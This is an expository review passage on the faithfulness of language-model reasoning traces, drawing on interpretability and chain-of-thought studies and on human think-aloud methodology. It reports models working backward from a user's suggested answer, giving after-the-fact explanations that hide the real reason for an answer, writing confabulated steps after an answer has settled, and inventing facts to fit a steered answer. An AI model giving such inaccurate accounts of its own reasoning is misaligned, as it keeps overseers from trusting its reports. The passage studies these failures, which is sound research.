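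Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it followed a hint. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate, by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backward from the suggestion and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, because 0.8 times 5 is 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, the trace changed to match them. But when the task involved the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64, as it wrote in its trace, and suggestions did not change the result. Whether the same model's trace is accurate or invented can therefore vary from one problem to the next.

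In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century," 100 times each. For each question, one item, such as Einstein, appeared in over 99% of the normal answers. The researchers then started the model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to leave that item out. Some sentences gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. With this sentence added, the item appeared in 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

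The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models acknowledged an extreme reason in 1% to 18% of cases and a plausible one in 14% to 71%. Otherwise they gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The acknowledgment rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question even when the item was still on the list.

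This experiment is evidence against trusting the explanations that a model gives afterward, but not against trusting the trace, which did contain the reason for the omission. Young found a similar gap using a keyword search, which detected acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. The reasons that Hao and colleagues inserted, like the unhelpful passages in Yang and colleagues' experiment, came from outside the model, so their effect doesn't show how often a model's own text determines its answer.

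### Answers that are readable before the first step

A pre-committed answer is one that researchers can read from a model's internal state before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such answers in five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each of 500 questions, they recorded the model's activations right after the words "Let's think step by step," then let it reason and answer. They averaged the activations for the questions the model answered "yes," did the same for "no," and took the difference between the two averages. They then used this difference to measure whether the activations for each of 500 new questions leaned toward "yes" or "no."

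The last column of the table shows how well this worked, measured as the chance that a question the model ends up answering "yes" leans further toward "yes" than one it ends up answering "no." Guessing would give .50. All figures are averages over the five models.

| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Final answer readable beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | .996 |
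| Judging social behavior | 85.8% | 85.6% | .996 |
| Judging statements about sports | 72.2% | 81.5% | .910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | .748 |

The method predicts the model's answers, whether or not they are correct. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right about anachronisms 67.2% of the time after reasoning, but the method predicted its answers almost perfectly (.988).

They also replaced the written reasoning with three dots to see whether the model needed it. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, one of the two tasks where the answer was easiest to read in advance. A pre-committed answer therefore looks like a default that the model keeps unless the written reasoning contradicts it.

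To test whether the pattern they found influences the answer, Cox and colleagues strengthened it while the model was writing. This often flipped the answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it stated correct facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. However, the researchers altered the activations at every token, including those of the final answer, and they acknowledge that this may partly have pushed the model toward a particular last word, rather than changing an earlier decision that then shaped the reasoning.

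None of the five models is a reasoning model. In a smaller test on one reasoning model, the researchers had some success predicting the model's answer in advance but little success changing it.

### Answers settled partway through

A model can also settle on an answer after it has written some of its reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked how likely each answer was after each step of several reasoning models' traces. The models typically moved from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. In such traces, the later steps add nothing to the answer, though the early ones may help produce it.

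Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when the answer is settled inside the model with when it appears in the text, using nine open models and seven sets of questions. At each step, they estimated from the model's internal state the probability that it would give the correct answer if it answered then. They counted the answer as settled if that probability was above 30%, and checked whether the text had already stated it. The internal state and the text agreed at only 61.9% of steps.

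The study attributes 58.0% of the mismatches it detected to models that keep writing after they have settled on an answer, a category it calls confabulated steps. Replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, less than replacing other steps did, so much of this text seems unnecessary for the answer.

But the 58.0% doesn't measure what share of steps follow an early decision. The study classes steps as confabulated mainly because the internal estimate barely moves, which can also happen when the estimate is low. A separate category, for answers that settle at least two steps before the text states them, makes up only 1.4% of the mismatches, and 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without it. The estimate also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model has settled on a wrong one.

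### Correct answers with invalid traces

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested the assumption that a correct answer comes with a valid trace. This is weaker than assuming that a model that gives a valid trace and a correct answer solved the problem that way. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. One problem asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees in the marsh and the number of each organ in a manatee. The training traces were all valid and covered problems of up to 15 operations.

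At 15 operations, 0.5% of the model's correct answers had an invalid trace. The figure rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, where the model still got 58% of the problems right. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations were well formed and had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to notice the error.

Some of these correct answers were probably luck. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22, and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. The study's counts imply that the model got about 30% of the problems right when its trace was invalid, so chance could account for a good part of the effect. Other errors were harmless. A step that uses the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands is invalid, but it gives the same result if both numbers are 21.

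Puduppully and colleagues also point out that they did not measure faithfulness. A trace that uses the wrong quantity may still be faithful, because the model may have used that quantity too. Their result is a reason not to treat a correct answer as confirmation of the steps above it, especially on problems harder than those the model was trained on.

### Adding 36 and 59

The second premise requires evidence about how the model produces its direct answer. In the best-known example, Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 36 + 59 in one word and found two routes running in parallel. One estimated the total at somewhere near 92. The other looked up the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, but the explanation the model generated afterward described carrying the 1.

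Anthropic suggests that models' explanations of their arithmetic differ from the methods they use because they learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but have to develop their own methods for calculating without written steps. Nisbett and Wilson's participants made a similar mistake when they explained their choices with a plausible theory.

This example doesn't test a chain of thought, because the explanation came after the answer. If the model had first written that 6 + 9 is 15 and that it carries the 1, it could have used those results to produce 95, and the trace would have accurately described that run. The trace would still have been wrong about how the model produced the direct answer, even though both runs ended in 95. So a faithful trace and a matching answer are not enough to establish the second premise.

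The two runs might still share some parts. The researchers found the component for numbers ending in 6 and 9 active in other settings, including a table of astronomical observation times, so it might also help the model write "6 + 9 = 15." But even if both runs use that component, the model may not go through the same steps in each.

In another of Anthropic's examples, the second premise seems roughly true. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A trace stating that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin would therefore describe an important part of how the model answers directly. The researchers had to examine the model as it answered directly to learn this,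 because a reader couldn't tell it from the trace. The explanation that the model adds 36 and 59 by carrying looks just as convincing, but doesn't match how the model adds them.

They could do so only for short prompts. Anthropic says its method captures a fraction of the model's computation and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours to analyze. The published examples are also cases where the method worked, so they don't show how often the second premise is true.

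Other research suggests that answering directly and answering with a chain of thought involve overlapping but different processes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites one study in which a chain of thought activated different internal features from a direct answer. It cites another in which models following written steps also worked on the problem through a shortcut from the question, and the two routes merged in the later layers. If these findings hold, something like the direct process can continue during a chain of thought without appearing in the text.

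### Moving internal states between runs

Researchers can test how much a model's runs with and without a reasoning trace have in common by moving part of one run into the other. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They had the model answer with a chain of thought and saved its internal state at each token. Then they asked the same question but told the model to give only the answer. Just before it began to write, they swapped in one of the saved states and checked whether the answer was now correct. On average, 17% of the saved states gave a correct answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

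For each question, they averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had not. Before the first token, they turned the direct run's state once to point in the resulting direction. The table shows the results.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average tokens written (Llama, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% | 1, 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% | 197, 245 |
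| Direct, turned toward states that worked | 85% | 86% | 19, 19 |
| Direct, turned toward states that failed | 9% | 16% | 4, 6 |
| Direct, turned toward the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% | 8, 15 |

These figures may not show that the model could already solve most of the questions directly and that a chain of thought only brings out this ability, because the researchers used the answer key to decide which states had worked. If the correct answer to a question is "yes," the states that worked are the ones that made the model answer "yes," and their average may just encode that answer. Of the 25 tasks, 22 are yes-or-no or multiple choice.

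The results for states that failed support this concern. When Llama judged whether logical expressions were true, turning its state toward them lowered its accuracy to 7%. The task has only two possible answers, so the model should have been right about half the time if those states merely lacked useful information. Unless some runs gave no readable answer, the states must have been pushing the model toward the wrong one. Turning Llama's state toward states that worked gave 100% accuracy.

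The arithmetic results are harder to explain by saying that the state carries the answer. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 86%, about the same as with a chain of thought. But the model no longer answered directly and instead wrote an average of 39 tokens, including short calculations such as "$21 + $50 = $71." In an earlier study by the same group, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), states from early in a chain worked more often than later ones. An early state is unlikely to contain a total that the model hasn't calculated yet, so it may instead prompt the model to start calculating.

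*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that, in six models, strengthening one or a few internal features at the first token was enough to produce coherent reasoning, even though the prompt had asked for a direct answer. A small internal change can therefore switch a model from answering directly to reasoning, but this doesn't show that both ways of answering use the same process.

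Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment shows that the late layers of the two runs represent information similarly enough for a state from one run to work in the other. It doesn't show that an unaltered direct run reaches such a state. The average direction for a task brought no improvement, even on the questions used to calculate it, and a first attempt to predict the right direction from the direct prompt alone also failed.

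### Why evidence for one premise can weaken the other

On GSM8K, Llama got 9% of the problems right when it answered directly and 85% with a chain of thought, so it solved at least 76% of them only when it could write out the steps. The traces may be good accounts of how it solved those problems, but it had no successful direct solution for them to describe. A developer could therefore learn almost nothing from them about how the model handles such problems without reasoning.

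For judgments of social behavior, by contrast, average accuracy was the same with and without reasoning, and the final answer was readable before the reasoning began, so asking for reasoning probably changed few answers. But if the model would have given the same answer without reasoning, the reasons in the trace may have played no part in it.

A trace supports a conclusion about the direct answer only if it records steps that the model would have taken without writing them down. Ericsson and Simon's Level 1 verbalization meets this condition because the thought is already in words and the person only has to say them aloud. The Dallas example comes close to meeting it for a model. Such cases may be common, but neither an accurate answer nor a sensible trace is enough to identify them.

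The reasons in a trace can be true even when the answer came first. A model may retrieve the fact that Messi plays football before it writes anything, use it to classify a sentence linking him to basketball as implausible, and then write the fact down as its reason. Cox and colleagues think that their method detects general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a decision in favor of one option. If so, the method doesn't show how the model arrived at the concept, and the trace may describe that correctly.

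A pre-committed answer may still differ from the one the model would have given directly. Cox and colleagues measured the model's state after it had read the request for reasoning and four worked examples. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 77.6% of the anachronism questions right when it answered directly, but only 67.2% with a chain of thought. Unless some of its answers were merely unreadable, the request changed at least a tenth of them. Yet the chain-of-thought answers were almost perfectly predictable before the model wrote a word, so the request and the examples may have changed them before the reasoning started. To find out, researchers would have to compare the pre-committed answer with the direct answer to the same question.

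### Cases that fit neither pattern

Across Cox and colleagues' four tasks, answers were least predictable where a chain of thought helped most. This pattern did not hold across models within the logic task, so early answers don't always go with useless reasoning. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning, more than any other model, and its answers were also the easiest to predict (.878). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict (.688). Its reasoning may have changed many answers without improving them on average, in which case the trace affected the answers even though it didn't help.

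Gemma 2 9B's judgments about sports are another exception. Its final answers were highly predictable before it wrote anything (.956), but replacing the reasoning with dots changed 52% of the correct answers. Perhaps the model leaned toward an answer but still needed the written facts to reach it. Or the dots may have disrupted its answers because the four examples in its prompt contained proper reasoning. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

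Li, Yang and colleagues found that chain of thought tended to help most where the timing of the answer in the text matched the model's internal state least (r = −.42). If useful reasoning recorded the answer as it took shape, one would expect the opposite. On ProsQA, a set of planning problems, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning answered 98.3% of the problems correctly, but text and internal state agreed at only about a third of the steps. The correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, and a rank correlation was not statistically significant. A model may also need only the first step or two of its reasoning, in which case the trace is useful even though most of it comes after the answer has settled.

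In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces in which they had scrambled the tokens of the opening sentences, about a fifth of the text. The model learned to write similarly meaningless openings followed by normal sentences, and none of its traces was a valid solution. Yet it solved 98.5% of the problems with 15 operations, compared with 98.8% for a model trained on clean traces and 24.7% for one trained to answer without any trace. The model needed to write something, but a reader can't follow its traces from beginning to end, even as an account of the run that produced them. The normal sentences may account for much of this accuracy, since it fell to 42.9% when the researchers scrambled the first half of the sentences.

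## How to test whether a request for reasoning has changed the answers

Before using think-aloud reports or reasoning traces to describe how people or models normally answer, a researcher should measure how much the request for reasoning changes the answers. With people, this means comparing a group that is asked for reasoning with a group that is not. With a model, the researcher can run the same items many times with and without the request and see which answers change.

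### Comparing people who talk with people who don't

The experimenter randomly assigns people to think aloud or work silently on the same items, and otherwise treats the groups alike. Güss (2018), in *What Is Going Through Your Mind?*, recommends a silent control group to test whether thinking aloud affects the process under study. In the campus study by Byrd and colleagues, both groups took the test in front of a researcher, so neither had more privacy. But the researcher recorded only the people who thought aloud, and people may try harder if they know others will hear their mistakes. Recording the silent group too would make the conditions more alike.

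The instructions should ask for thoughts, not reasons. *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, a study of questionnaires about habits, asked people to talk "as if you were alone in the room speaking to yourself." The researcher spoke only to remind people to keep talking after 10 seconds of silence, and sat out of view, which gives people less reason to explain themselves.

Ericsson and Simon recommend letting participants practice thinking aloud because many people, especially students, expect to have to describe or explain their thoughts to someone. The practice should involve solving a problem. Byrd's participants only read out a sentence and a number, which gave them little experience of voicing their thoughts. In *Beyond retrofitting*, a project to develop a reading test, students practiced on an anagram and a short reading passage. The silent group should do the same practice problems,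 or the talkers will have had more preparation.

Reminders should follow a fixed rule, and the experimenter should record when each one occurs. Comparing items with and without reminders won't show what the reminders do, because people tend to fall silent on hard items. A better test would randomly assign people to get a reminder after either 10 or 30 seconds of silence.

Ericsson and Simon also call for a task analysis, a list of the methods people could use given what they know. Researchers can use the list to infer possible methods from wrong answers, even in the silent group. Someone who answers 900 for 24 × 36 may have calculated 25 × 36 and forgotten to subtract 36, while someone who answers 844 may have used the schoolbook method and forgotten a carry. If 900 is common among silent people and rare among those who talk, talking has probably changed the method.

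Researchers should report accuracy and time taken for everyone assigned to each group. Excluding participants who were asked to think aloud but stopped talking would mean comparing a selected group with an unselected one.

Experimenters should also check whether the same items are hard in both conditions, by correlating the items' success rates between the groups. Even two silent groups would not agree perfectly, because they contain different people. Splitting one condition's participants at random and correlating the halves gives a benchmark, provided all the groups compared are the same size. In the Game of 24, Wurgaft and colleagues found correlations of .79 between conditions and .83 within the think-aloud condition.

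This check would miss an effect that was the same for every item, because the correlation would not change if talking made every item 10 points harder. Effects that vary between items are also hard to detect when the items differ widely in difficulty. Suppose success rates vary across items with a standard deviation of 20 points, and talking raises some and lowers others, typically by about 8 points. A correlation of .83 within one condition would then fall only to about .78 between conditions. The Game of 24 result is therefore compatible with sizable effects on single problems. A statistical model that estimates how much the effect of talking varies between items is a more direct test, but it requires many responses to each item.

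### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Suppose people solve 50% of the problems in silence and 46% when they think aloud. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent responses needed in each condition is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and significance level. With .50 and .46, n is about 2,450. An experiment with 300 responses per condition would miss the difference about five times in six.

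Responses from the same person are not independent, because someone who solves one problem is more likely to solve the next. If each person answers m problems and their responses correlate by ρ, the required number of responses grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 problems each and a correlation of .2, the factor is 2.8, so each condition needs about 6,860 responses from 686 people. Having everyone do half the problems silently and half aloud would take fewer people, since each person is compared with themselves. The order should then be random, though talking during one half may still affect work on the other.

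Byrd and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that thinking aloud would not significantly hinder performance. A small sample makes such a hypothesis easier to confirm, because any difference is less likely to reach significance. In the body of the paper, they report that they did not detect an effect among their 99 participants, but in the abstract they make the stronger claim that "thinking aloud did not disrupt test performance." Even if the two groups had scored exactly the same, the 95% interval for the difference would have run from a loss of about .4 standard deviations to a gain of the same size.

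An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The researcher first sets a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and then runs two tests, one of whether the effect is above −5 and one of whether it is below +5. If both are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between those limits.

| Accuracy aloud minus silent | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
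|---|---|---|
| −1 point | −3 to +1 | Any effect is smaller than 5 points |
| −1 point | −8 to +6 | Undecided |
| −3 points | −4.5 to −1.5 | There is a loss, but it is smaller than 5 points |
| −8 points | −10 to −6 | The loss is larger than 5 points |

The results in the first two rows would both be "not significant" on a conventional test, but only the first is good evidence that talking had little effect.

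The margin should depend on how people will use the scores. On a 40-item test, 5 percentage points is two items, which may be harmless when comparing schools but not for a student near the pass mark. Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterward they can always find one wide enough to claim equivalence. If asking for reasoning has no effect and people solve about half the problems, researchers need about 2,680 independent responses per condition for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 4 percentage points. Halving the margin quadruples that number.

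The same applies to models. Kou and colleagues, who studied how thinking changes the reading of "some," set a margin of 3 points in advance. For word pairs such as "good" and "excellent," only 2 of 42 models met it. Some of the other 40 changed clearly. Where the change was not significant, the test still didn't establish that thinking had made no difference.

### Comparing a model with itself

The cleanest comparison uses the same weights with thinking switched on and off, and keeps the question, worked examples, answer format and sampling settings the same. Providers' settings can make this difficult. In the fraction study by Zhang and colleagues, the reasoning setting for Claude Haiku 4.5 took effect only at a temperature of 1.0, the highest of the three they used. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. Comparing answers at 1.0 with answers at the lower temperatures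 therefore also compared different amounts of reasoning.

If the model has no switch for turning reasoning on and off, the prompts have to differ, and rewording alone can change answers. The researcher can estimate the effect of rewording by adding a third prompt that rewords the direct request without asking for reasoning. If that prompt also changes many answers, the researcher can't attribute all the changes to the request for reasoning.

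Each item needs several runs in each condition, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. But more runs don't replace more items. Ten runs on each of 200 items give 2,000 answers from only 200 items, so the confidence interval for an average should come from resampling items, as Kou and colleagues did. They also settled their prompts and their rules for reading answers on half of the items, and took their findings from the other half.

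A program usually extracts the final answer from the model's text, and it may fail more often in one condition. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time with or without reasoning, but the program can't extract an answer from 5% of the responses that contain reasoning, because they ran out of tokens or ended in an unexpected format. If these are marked wrong, accuracy with reasoning will appear to fall to 66.5%. Leaving them out can also mislead, since unfinished responses are more likely on hard items. The researcher should report unreadable answers separately and read a sample of them. The direct condition can have the same problem. When Kou and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block into Phi-4-mini-reasoning's responses, 11% of its answers were invalid.

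A "direct" answer may also follow unintended reasoning. With thinking off, a model can still write its reasoning in the visible response, and some services run reasoning that users never see. The researcher can limit the response to the length of an answer, count every token the model produced, and check whether the provider billed for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues turned thinking off for one model, Kimi K2.6, but ran the others at low reasoning effort where that setting existed, so some of their direct tables may have followed hidden reasoning.

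When thinking can't be turned off, the researcher has to use an empty reasoning block or the lowest effort setting as the baseline, and neither is equivalent to turning thinking off. Kou and colleagues compared two baselines on Qwen3-8B, which lets users turn thinking off. Thinking reduced how often the model read "some" as "not all" by 28.2 points compared with thinking off and by 39.7 points compared with an inserted empty block, a difference of 11.5 points. Researchers should report which baseline they used and how many tokens the model wrote at each setting. If they compared low and high effort, they should describe the comparison that way.

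### Counting the answers that switch

Suppose a model answers 200 items once directly and once after reasoning, and gets 140 right each time.

| | Right after reasoning | Wrong after reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right directly | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Wrong directly | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Suppose accuracy on a 200-item test is 70% both with a request for reasoning and without one (the direct condition), but 60 items switch between right and wrong. Some would have switched anyway, so the researcher repeats the direct condition to find out how many. The two direct runs differ on 20 items, so switching between conditions exceeds this noise by 40 items, or a fifth of the test.

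The calculation assumes that answers after reasoning are equally noisy. If two reasoning runs differed on 40 items, the right benchmark would be the average of 20 and 40, and the excess would be only 30. The reason for using the average is clearest for a single item. Let p be the chance of a right answer directly and q the chance after reasoning. One run of each kind will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two direct runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two reasoning runs with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these from the disagreement between conditions leaves

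(p − q)²

An item adds zero to the excess if reasoning leaves the chance of a right answer unchanged, and one if reasoning turns certain success into certain failure, or the reverse. A total excess of 40 over the test means that reasoning changed the chances on at least 40 items, apart from sampling error. The actual number of items is probably higher, because an item whose chance falls from 90% to 40% adds only .25 to the total. The total also leaves out wrong answers that changed to different wrong answers.

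Several runs at an ordinary temperature, along with the reworded direct prompt, give a better idea of which changes come from reasoning than runs at temperature zero do. At temperature zero, repeated runs can be nearly identical even when one answer is only slightly more likely than another, and a trivial change in wording might reverse the result.

Suppose a test developer wants to use the traces as response-process evidence for the model's direct scores. On 60 of the 200 items, the trace leads to a different result from the direct answer it is supposed to explain, so the equal totals don't show that all the traces are relevant. The other 140 traces are better candidates, though the model may have reached the same answer by a different process when it answered directly.

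### What traces reveal about test items

In Zhang and colleagues' fraction study, skill tables derived from traces overlapped less with the experts' table than tables the models filled in directly (.809 against .877). The difference is about three of the table's 44 cells (11 items by four skills). GPT-4o mini was an exception, with an overlap of at least .864 from traces and .795 directly. The trace tables matched the experts on all four skills for 36% of items, compared with 56% for the direct tables. Over 100 runs, 41% of cells changed at least once in the trace tables, compared with 25% in the direct tables.

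The traces helped the researchers find the sources of the disagreements. In the conditions they examined, 29 of 32 disagreements were skills that the experts had listed but that were missing from the traces. Some of these depended on an instruction not to use the "simplifying" label when a result was already in its simplest form, whereas the experts had classified items by type, whether or not the particular numbers needed simplifying. When the researchers removed the labeling rules for Claude Haiku 4.5, most of the affected entries reversed. So the wording of the request partly determined which skills the items seemed to require.

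Labels can also be right when the solution is wrong. On ten altered versions of one item, GPT-4o mini got five answers right but labeled all four required skills on eight of them. In other cases, it carried out a step but labeled it as a different skill. For instance, it borrowed from the whole number in a step labeled "simplifying."

The experts' table is also an imperfect standard. Zhang and colleagues tested the tables against 536 people's responses to the items. A table derived from DeepSeek v4 Flash's traces fitted these responses about as well as the experts' table, although the two tables had an overlap of only .818. But the choice of table matters, because the two gave 36% of people different skill profiles. The better-fitting table may not be the correct one, so developers should also have experts review the cells where the tables differ.

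A test developer usually wants to know how students solve an item, but even an accurate trace shows how the model solved it. The developer could ask the model to imitate a student. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested this with 630 utterances from 10 students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They asked GPT-4.1 to continue as a novice student would. Its continuations were longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before. After a student said only "Two atoms," the model set out a solution to the whole problem.

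The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that the student would get the next step right. Its average estimate was 69% when it saw only the student's last utterance and 83% when it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback. The students actually got about 36% of the steps right. Asking for a right-or-wrong prediction instead reduced the overestimate to 6 percentage points with only the last utterance and 20 with the fuller context. The model was still poor at telling which steps would succeed, and the extra context didn't make its predictions much more informative.

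Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn from polished solutions, which leave out the hesitation and memory limits of real students. They deliberately used short prompts, so detailed instructions or training on real think-aloud reports might do better. Their main results come from one older model and a few students in one subject.

A larger comparison suggests a similar problem when models reason as themselves. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 192,000 traces from 18 models and 1,346 think-aloud reports from people. When people got a problem wrong, their reports became incoherent and contained more comments on what they did and didn't know, whereas the models' traces remained highly coherent even when they led to wrong answers. A developer who looks for confusion to find a badly worded item or a common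 misconception may therefore see it in students' reports but miss it in a model's traces.

Students' reports require interpretation too. *Beyond retrofitting* coded its reports for 15 reading subskills, and a second coder who checked four of them agreed 81.4% of the time. Güss prefers a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If there were only two codes and both coders used the same one 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance, and 81.4% agreement would give a kappa of only about .42. With 15 codes, chance agreement is probably much lower, so 81.4% is more reassuring.
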